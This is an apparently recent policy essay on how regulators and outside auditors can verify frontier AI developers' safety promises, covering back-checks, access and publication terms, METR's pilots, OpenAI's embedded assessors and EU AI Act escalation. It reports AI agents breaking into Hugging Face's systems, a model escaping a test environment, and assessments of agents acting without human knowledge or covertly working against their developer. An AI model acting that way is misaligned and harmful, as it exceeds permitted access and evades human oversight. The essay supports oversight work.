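Back-checks work best when two honest auditors should get the same answer. A second team can reread the same sample of release records, or re-run a biological test on the same version of a model if the developer has kept a copy. Suppose an audit covers 40 claims, the auditor has invented its findings on ten of them, and a second team rechecks eight claims at random. If the team has a 50% chance of recognising each invented finding it rechecks, it will catch at least one in about two out of three such audits.

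Open-ended attempts to break a model's safeguards are harder to compare, because two competent teams may find different weaknesses. The back-check can confirm that the first team did the work it described, but a difference in results does not prove that either team was careless. Duflo and colleagues mention another method, a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which the regulator secretly changes something at random and sees whether the auditor reports it. For AI, engineers could plant a known flaw in a test model and record how often each auditor finds it.

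#### Pay for accuracy

A bonus for auditors needs a trustworthy benchmark, so it can only come after the back-checks. It should reward auditors for findings that agree with the back-checks or for discovering planted flaws. Paying auditors for every breach they report would give them a reason to report breaches that did not happen.

### Taking management's word for it

An independent auditor can still miss a breach if it checks little more than the company's description of itself. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments, and its report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. But in December 2015 Facebook had learned that the developer of a quiz app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica,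 a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people could have been affected.

A control can work exactly as management describes it and still fail to protect anyone. For example, Facebook might require every app developer to accept a data policy, and an assessor might confirm that they all did, but that would not show whether the developers followed the policy after receiving the data.

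In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order on Facebook. Its assessors now have to gather facts, draw samples and run tests themselves, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor.

A management statement, like a hand-picked test log, is weak evidence because a non-compliant developer can produce one too. Suppose an inspector thinks a developer is equally likely to have run every required test or skipped some. If compliant developers always sign a statement of compliance and non-compliant ones sign it 95% of the time, a signed statement raises the probability of compliance from 50% to 51%. A clean result from a records check that catches half of non-compliant developers raises it from 50% to 67%.

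### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating problem

Some proposals would make independent verification a competitive industry. In one from Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses independent verification organisations to certify that developers meet them. Developers join voluntarily and receive partial protection from liability. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023, in which private regulators could also penalise the companies they oversee.

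Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that such verifiers could keep factual questions about safety separate from political decisions about what to do. Supporters also expect competition to make verifiers improve their methods, which a government department might be slow to do.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl replies in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the same design failed in finance. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bundles. If one agency refused the top grade, a bank could take its business to another. The government certified the agencies, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten them, while they would have lost customers at once if they had been strict. Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete on speed and price in the same way, and to apply the lowest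 standard the government allows.

Research on ratings supports part of this argument. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The proposals deter a verifier from being lenient mainly by threatening to revoke its licence. As with developers, the expected loss must be at least as large as the gain. If leniency earns a verifier an extra $10 million a year and its licence is worth $100 million, the chance of losing the licence must be at least 10% a year. If the government revokes licences only after a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the expected loss is $1 million a year and leniency is profitable. Back-checks could make leniency more likely to be detected before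 anyone is harmed.

Scholl notes that reformers of the rating agencies discussed random assignment, but he thinks it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation among AI verifiers. That seems too pessimistic, because a regulator could assign developers at random while giving more assignments, or higher fees, to verifiers whose findings hold up in back-checks. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate, much as Gujarat's auditors did in the second year. A harder problem is that developers can leave a voluntary scheme once its verifiers become strict, unless the protection from liability outweighs the burden of stricter checks.

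### Reviewing whether a developer follows its framework

The contract with any auditor has to state the audit's purpose, because many outside assessments evaluate a model without verifying the developer's promises. In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, divides the design of such a review into six questions and suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches to each. The answers below are illustrations for the hypothetical developer, not the paper's recommendations.

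| Question | A light review | A demanding review |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it? | One firm that the developer hires | A team that a central fund selects, with a second team for back-checks |
| What can the reviewer see? | The framework and written procedures | Also test logs, billing records and staff |
| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | By comparing procedures with the framework | By testing separate claims on a random sample of releases |
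| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The findings, and what the reviewer could not check |
| How do the findings affect releases? | Managers consider them | A serious breach holds back the release |
| When does it happen? | Once a year | Every year, and before each major release |

According to the paper, reviews are likely to increase compliance and give both the company and outsiders more confidence. It also lists information security risks, extra costs and possible damage to a company's reputation. The risk to reputation could discourage developers from volunteering, because a developer that publishes a critical review may look worse than a rival that never commissioned one. Requiring reviews of every developer would remove this disadvantage.

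In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, have not closed this gap. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company links the work to its promises under the White House Accord. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

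The tasks are still useful. For example, Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against the company and assess whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

### Which audits the regulator should run itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes to see when governments do the audits themselves. The cases included aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to be more involved where an accident could harm many outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, verification was expensive, and the auditor had to handle sensitive information. Private auditors did more where there were many products or companies to check and the methods were standardised.

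They derive a sequence of decisions from this. The regulator first judges how critical the audit is and assigns it to public staff or experts it appoints if it is highly critical. It then considers who has the needed skills and capacity, or could build them efficiently. For AI, they recommend direct public involvement in tests of critical risks that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public supervision could audit governance, most security arrangements and standard black-box test results.

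The study describes what governments do, but Stein and colleagues say that they did not directly measure how well it works. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of risk from that of history or politics. Still, their division of labour fits the hypothetical developer's biological promise fairly well. Government specialists would test the model with its safeguards off, because the results could help someone build a weapon. Private auditors could check the dates in release records, as long as the developer did not choose them and public staff repeated part of their work.

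Even this limited role would need a large staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of people for audits, and that a single threat might occupy up to a dozen of them. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

The estimate is rough. It scales staff numbers in other industries to an American generative AI industry with revenue of $25 billion, only slightly more than the hypothetical developer's own revenue. Stein and colleagues warn that the need for audits may not grow in proportion to revenue. A regulator would get a better estimate by counting major releases and the tests each one needs.

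### Auditor capacity in late 2026

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the small group of private evaluators, mostly non-profits, and quotes a Brown University computer scientist who sees money as the main problem. Raising money has become much easier for METR, at least. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from philanthropic donors. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

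At $1 million each, that sum would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits, although METR also plans to spend it on research and incident investigations. Finding people is harder. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

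Press figures on workforce size are a poor guide to audit capacity. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 working on artificial general intelligence. The claim includes no count of auditors.

The terms of individual projects are more informative. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, while Transluce's first project will last six weeks. According to METR's summaries, one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and one person each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Projects of Apollo's size at all twelve developers with published frameworks would take 24 person-years in total and would cover none of the document, process or security claims in the hypothetical developer's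 biological promise.

The work is also concentrated. Between March and early November 2026, METR listed eight reviews, tests or evaluations of particular companies' models and safeguards, six of Anthropic's and two of OpenAI's. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This experience lets METR compare developers, but a mistake in its methods could affect conclusions about all of them.

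According to its donation page, METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This policy protects it from one kind of pressure, but METR still needs the companies' permission to see their internal systems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided. Evaluators also face security threats. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its computer systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A regulator that relies on private auditors therefore has to check their security as well as their findings.

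A reputation for accuracy is worth more to an auditor with few competitors, which should encourage honesty. Duflo and colleagues agree but note that even highly concentrated American audit markets have not reliably produced accurate reports without government oversight. Concentration also makes back-checks difficult, because they require a second team with similar skills and no stake in the first team's result. A regulator could start by paying another organisation to repeat a fifth of METR's tests. That would check METR's work and train a second team that could later audit developers itself.

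## Agreeing access, confidentiality and publication

Even an auditor whom the developer neither chose nor pays has to work with the developer's computers, records and staff. So before the audit starts, the two sides have to agree on what the auditor may see, how it must protect that information, and what it may publish. They should settle this in writing early, because once the developer knows the findings, it can tell which terms to resist.

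The agreement has to cover at least nine terms. The compromises in the table are illustrative, though some real contracts contain similar ones. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

| Term | What the developer fears | What the auditor needs | A workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | Rivals learn about an unreleased model | The models in use, including internal ones, with safeguards on and off | The contract covers the most capable model in use on a fixed date, and the auditor calls it by a codename |
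| Reasoning traces | Rivals use the traces to train a copy | The unedited text, because a summary may omit signs of deception | The auditor reads the raw traces on the premises and publishes only short extracts |
| Documents | Trade secrets leak, or a court later sees damaging papers | Logs, approvals and internal reviews that the auditor picks | The auditor picks from a full index, which also lists the papers that stay closed |
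| Staff interviews | Employees reveal secrets or speak carelessly | Private conversations with people the auditor picks | Staff get written permission to discuss listed topics, and no manager attends |
| Time | The audit delays a release | Time to design new tests and follow up surprises | A fixed minimum, which grows if the developer delivers evidence late |
| Security rules | Thieves get in through the auditor | Its own tools for analysis | The auditor uses company machines, with its tools installed after a security check |
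| Redaction | The report reveals secrets or dangerous details | Enough evidence in public to support its conclusions | The developer can remove only listed kinds of information, and the auditor marks each gap |
| Right to publish | The report is wrong, or describes a flaw that attackers can use | Publication without the developer's approval | The developer has a fixed period to correct errors and repair flaws |
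| Failed talks | The public blames it for a reasonable refusal | A quick ruling, or freedom to explain why it stopped | A named outsider rules within days, and either side may leave if the auditor can publish the reason |

An auditor can address some of the security concerns before negotiations begin. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to facts that METR keeps from most of its own staff. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

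Publication terms differ widely. A questionnaire for AI companies, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), lists several ways outside evaluators' findings can reach the public. They range from evaluators publishing without approval once the model is released to the company reviewing the report and publishing it itself. A company can also promise in advance to include the evaluator's report, without redactions, in its own description of the model, which protects the wording but lets the company decide when the report comes out.

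Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is a fair request when the finding is a hole in a model's safeguards, because a delay protects the public. Without a deadline, though, the developer could block the report by leaving the hole open. A finding that nobody ran a promised test needs no delay, because an attacker cannot exploit it.

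### Managed access at chemical sites

Diplomats faced the same conflict between secrecy and inspection when they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of a site, which might be a military base or a factory whose owner has valuable trade secrets. The inspected state has to let the inspectors in, but under the convention's rules on managed access, it can negotiate how they see each part of the site.

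The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter rather than all of them.

In return, wherever the state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

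Suppose inspectors want to examine a reaction vessel, and the factory objects that the vessel's design would reveal how it makes a medicine. The inspectors only need to know whether the vessel has held a nerve agent, so the factory can keep the design hidden and instead let them test a sample from the outlet for listed chemicals only. This works only if the inspectors can say exactly what they want to find out, which is another reason to split a commitment into separate claims before negotiating.

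Two further rules would suit AI audits. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The inspected state may ask for confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons to be removed from the draft, but the inspecting organisation's secretariat decides whether to agree.

The rules have been little tested in real disputes, because no state requested a challenge inspection during the convention's first 25 years. They also rest on a treaty that obliges the state to admit inspectors, whereas most AI evaluators still get access by invitation.

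### Weights, code and training data

Model weights are fairly easy to protect because an auditor rarely needs a copy of them. The auditor can compare the tested model with the released one by watching the developer compute a fingerprint of each, and can test what the model can do by sending it requests on the developer's machines. To study the model's internal activity, the auditor can write an analysis program for the developer to inspect and run. The developer then returns only the results.

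The developer can also limit how much data the auditor takes out. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would occupy two terabytes. If the auditor could export only ten megabytes of results a day, copying the weights out would take about 550 years.

This limit does not protect code, because a valuable training method might fit on one page. For code, the auditor has to narrow the question. If the hypothetical developer claims that a filter screened biological requests on a certain date, it can show the auditor the filter and hide the surrounding code. The auditor then checks that the filter file's fingerprint matches the one in the deployed software and sends test requests through the filter. If doubts remain about the hidden files, the auditor can pick some at random for one team member to read on the premises.

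Training data can be checked in a way that is closer to the restricted chemical test. METR has proposed that investigators use AI classifiers to search a developer's training data and count how often similar incidents occurred during training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The developer could run the search itself and release only the counts. The auditor would still need evidence that the developer searched the right dataset, such as a fingerprint of the dataset deposited when training began.

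Managed access cannot settle every claim about a model. Even full access to the weights would not prove that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, whereas laboratory tests can reliably detect a nerve agent.

### METR's pilot with four developers

In early 2026 METR negotiated with four rival companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and examined how each company used AI internally, so it did not depend on the release of a particular model.

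Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning traces. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its capabilities were improving.

The work then went through four stages:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
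3. METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve.
4. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The companies therefore controlled which of their facts became public, but not what METR concluded. This was an improvement for METR, which had previously needed companies' approval for some evaluation reports. The separation is still incomplete, because a conclusion is hard to defend in public when its evidence must stay private.

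#### How METR declared redactions

The report says at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR judged what counted as important and acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. Some details that supported the report's main claims were removed without any mark in the text.

METR was more specific in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of an Anthropic risk report and lists the private evidence from METR's earlier review. This evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a list shows readers how much evidence a conclusion is based on, even though they cannot read the evidence itself. A regulator could require a list like this for every audit,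 along with a visible mark and a reason wherever the developer has removed something.

#### The option to leave silently

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR announcing its departure. This probably made it easier to recruit companies for an untested process, but it also means the public cannot know whether another company took part and left.

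An industry can look safer than it is if companies can withdraw from an assessment without this being disclosed. Suppose ten companies join and five have a serious problem. If each of those five has a 60% chance of leaving and each of the others has a 20% chance, the report will on average cover two companies with the problem and four without it. Readers would see the problem in a third of the companies covered, although half of the original ten have it.

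METR also describes how its need for good relations with the companies affected the text. It challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Those choices are understandable in a voluntary pilot, and METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. But a regulator would need such comparisons to decide which company to inspect more closely.

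### The August inquiry at OpenAI

Terms are harder to agree for an investigation after an accident, because the company already knows that something went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research who was under contract to METR.

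The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, according to the opening of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (reposted by beSpacific, 2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as in scope (Greenblatt, 2026). Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. The report has the same kind of redaction statement as the spring pilot.

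OpenAI originally allowed the team two days, then invited it back twice. The extra visits let the team review more data and run further experiments after it found gaps in the evidence. But it still had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the team's warning that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. The short access therefore reduced the quality of the findings as well as their number.

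The team also could not run the main model involved. OpenAI explained that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either, according to quotations in the LessWrong comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. OpenAI had a plausible safety reason for doing this. Under a duty like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would still have had to offer another way to answer the team's questions, such as a supervised test on an isolated machine.

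These terms fell well short of what METR wanted for a thorough inquiry. In July, METR had published a proposal on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR called for the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. METR also accepted that narrower first inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner, which fairly describes what happened in August.

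Some LessWrong commenters argued that the inquiry was not independent, since OpenAI could redact the report and refuse future access. Their objection is a good reason to want guaranteed access, but it does not make the findings worthless. The team declared its scope at the start, so readers can see that the report covers the agents' conduct during one week. It gives no basis for judging whether OpenAI responded well.

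### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders more lasting access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will be able to follow training and release decisions, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

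The contracts took longer to agree. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters later reported, in an article published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the agreement with METR. Anthropic argues that deep access lets evaluators read dangerous or commercially sensitive material that the company cannot publish, and then publish their reasoned conclusions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, works under tighter terms. OpenAI's agreements followed in November, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one of them.

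| Agreement | What the evaluator gets | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions |
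| Anthropic and SecureBio | A review of the chemical and biological chapter in Anthropic's August risk report | A narrow task with more limited access | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw reasoning traces, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI approves the staff and any further access | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

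METR has the strongest publication rights of the three and can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators with the same right but less access. The ban on seeing a model's architecture (its internal design) could still matter, because the architecture can affect how much of its reasoning the model writes out. If METR needed to know about this effect, Anthropic could answer specific questions or run an agreed test without revealing the architecture.

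Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does more to disclose limits on access than to remove them. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. It oversees OpenAI's managers but is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

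The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Outsiders can partly test a released model, but they have no way to learn about one that only employees use unless results are published. A better rule would let Transluce publish its conclusion about the risk without the model's name or exact scores. Transluce says that the pilot does not amount to employee-like access.

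OpenAI's other agreements also leave it with considerable control. Mother Jones reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and that it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. In that proposal, METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training might suppress evidence of worse misbehaviour. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the footnote and Apollo's terms come from the companies themselves.)

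Assessors' contact with employees drew some of the sharpest criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a skipped test in confidence is therefore unlikely to go to Apollo.

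OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they have learned informally. It also said the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Written confirmation is useful because it stops an assessor from publishing a misunderstanding. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, the assessor needs the right to say so.

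### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on staff contact had already caused a public dispute. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much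 to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said the dismissals would make other staff afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had discussed in their public letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was completing contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI had earlier said the researchers handled information outside established procedures, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

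Outsiders cannot establish what happened from these statements, because they have not examined the private conversations and internal investigation involved. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR in November, although it covers less than METR wanted. The narrower scope may have nothing to do with the dismissals.

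Whichever account is right, the dispute shows why permission to speak should be in writing. The contract can name each official contact, list the topics that person may discuss, and require both sides to log the documents they exchange. If the company later alleges a leak, an outside arbiter can compare the log with the permission. This protects employees who followed the rules and helps the company prove real breaches. The auditor should keep the only record of private interviews, because a log that managers can read would reveal who had spoken.

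### Recording a refusal or a narrower scope

When a developer has a good reason to refuse a request, the auditor can do little except record the refusal accurately. The record should contain the original request, the developer's reason, any alternative it offered, and which conclusion the missing evidence affects. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would make such records easier to compare.

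Suppose the hypothetical developer has made 20 major releases, and an auditor asks for the approval record of each. The developer supplies 17 and withholds three on legal advice, but offers to have an independent lawyer confirm the dates. The lawyer can confirm two. The auditor could then write: "We confirmed that the biological test came before release in 17 cases. A lawyer confirmed two more from records we did not see. We could not check the last." If the auditor wrote only that the developer "cooperated with the review", readers would not learn how many releases were checked, or by whom.

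The report should include a similar statement when both sides agreed the scope beforehand. Because the auditor never asked for material outside that scope, its absence is no reason for suspicion or reassurance. For instance, the August inquiry could reasonably leave out OpenAI's planned repairs, but readers should not take the omission as approval of them. If the developer insisted on the limit, the report should say so.

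An auditor should sometimes decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists the models Apollo has examined, records that it declined to provide a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Financial auditors do the same when they cannot obtain enough evidence. The auditor should give the reason along with the decision, because too little time, too little access and ambiguous results have different implications.

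#### What a refusal implies

A refusal to grant access is weak evidence of a breach if a compliant developer would probably have refused too. Suppose an auditor thinks a developer is equally likely to have kept or broken its promise, and asks for a copy of the training code. If 90% of compliant developers and all non-compliant ones would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a breach only from 50% to 53%.

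The auditor then offers to visit the developer's premises and read only the relevant section. Among the developers that refused the first request, suppose 10% of the compliant ones and 60% of the non-compliant ones refuse this too. A second refusal raises the probability of a breach to 87%. The compromise removes most of the innocent reasons for refusing, so even a refusal gives the auditor useful evidence.

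The 10% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If 40% of compliant developers would reject the offer, perhaps because their security teams distrust all visitors, the probability of a breach rises only to about 63%. A regulator can improve the guess by making the same offer to every developer and recording the answers. If eleven of twelve accept, the twelfth's refusal is stronger evidence of a breach. The regulator can then ask that developer for its reasons in writing or, where the law allows, compel access.

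## Escalating from questions to full inspection

A regulator can put the same questions to every developer with little effort. Running its own tests on a model, with access to the weights and the company's computers, can occupy scarce specialists for months. Regulators therefore tend to start with quick checks of every developer and reserve the slower methods for those whose answers are missing, contradict other records or describe something dangerous.

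Missing, contradictory and alarming answers call for different responses. If an answer is missing, the regulator may only need to set a deadline and legally compel a reply. If two records conflict, such as when a test log is dated before the model file existed, the regulator needs another record that could show which one is wrong. If the answer is alarming, the developer may still be honest. A company that truthfully reports that a model broke out of its test environment may have kept every promise, but the regulator now knows that a breach could do more harm than it had assumed.

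### When to move up and when to stop

Suppose a regulator sees a 10% chance that a developer has broken its promise to run the biological test before each release. It asks for the test logs. The check fails if a log is missing or its dates do not fit, which happens with 60% of developers that broke the promise and 10% of those that kept it. After a failed check, the probability of a breach is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%.

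After a passed check, it is 4.7%.

Whether 40% justifies a full examination depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability of a breach, d the chance that the examination finds it, H the harm that finding it would prevent, and c the cost of the examination. The regulator should move up when

p × d × H > c.

If the harm is $100 million, as in the inspection game, and a full examination costs $10 million, including the developer's own costs, and finds 80% of breaches, the threshold is 12.5%. A full examination is worth its cost after a failed document check, but not after a passed one or for a developer the regulator knows nothing about.

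Fully examining all twelve developers with published frameworks would cost $120 million. If the regulator checks documents first, an average of 1.8 fail, and fully examining those costs $18 million. This approach finds 60% as many breaches as examining all twelve, for about 15% of the money.

A cheap intermediate check can save more. For example, the regulator could first ask for billing records that show a computing job of the right size on the right date. Suppose that, among developers that failed the first check, 90% of the compliant ones and 15% of the noncompliant ones can produce such records. If the developer produces them, the probability of a breach falls from 40% to 10%, and the regulator stops without a full examination. If it cannot, the probability rises to 85%.

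Under the same rule, a regulator should sometimes skip the early stages. If a breach could cause $1 billion of harm, the threshold falls to 1.25%, and even developers that passed the document check are worth a full examination.

Of the developers that broke the promise, 40% still pass the document check. If only failed checks led to a full examination, a developer with convincing paperwork would never face one, so the regulator must also examine some developers at random. With the earlier gain of $40 million and sanction of $600 million, the rate of random examinations needed to deter a single breach is 40 / (0.8 × 600) = 8.3% a year, or one developer in twelve.

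These probabilities are guesses, and a regulator with a dozen developers will not soon have the data to improve them much. It would do better to publish the events that lead to the next stage than to announce a percentage. These could include a question still unanswered after one extension, two conflicting records, or an incident the developer failed to report. When the regulator stops escalating, it should record why and which questions remain open, so that it does not later mistake a decision to save money for a finding of compliance.

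### The European Union's ladder

The EU AI Act has the most developed stages of escalation for frontier AI. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those with systemic risk, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could engage with them only informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained three powers to compel them, designed to escalate in sequence.

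| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it can get or order |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | At any time | Whatever the developer offers |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs to assess compliance | Documents and written answers by a deadline |
| Structured dialogue | Before using Article 91, 92 or 93, if the AI Office chooses | An account of internal tests, safeguards and procedures |
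| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Access to the model for the Commission or its experts |
| Requested measures (Article 93) | When the developer has to comply with its duties or reduce a risk | Changes to safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Proceedings | When it suspects conduct that could lead to a fine | Preliminary findings, the developer's defence and a decision |

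According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the developer must supply and the deadline. The AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information", which could mislead recipients because companies need not answer a "simple" request under separate rules for AI systems. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that developers of general-purpose models risk a fine if they ignore a request.

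Before the Commission demands access to a model, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue and ask the developer to explain how it tested the model and what safeguards it uses. Most of the negotiation can take place at this stage. The two sides can settle many of the terms that METR had to negotiate with its hosts, but here the developer knows that the Commission can compel access if the talks fail.

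The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation, which fit the decision rule fairly well because one depends on what the Commission still doesn't know and the other on the danger. The Commission may test whether a developer complies only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may investigate systemic risk without first finding the developer's answers inadequate, particularly after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue such an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

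### What compelled access includes

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how evaluations work. The Commission must specify in its decision the technical means, the components it wants to see and the time limit. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a developer cannot formally comply while answering test requests too slowly for a proper evaluation.

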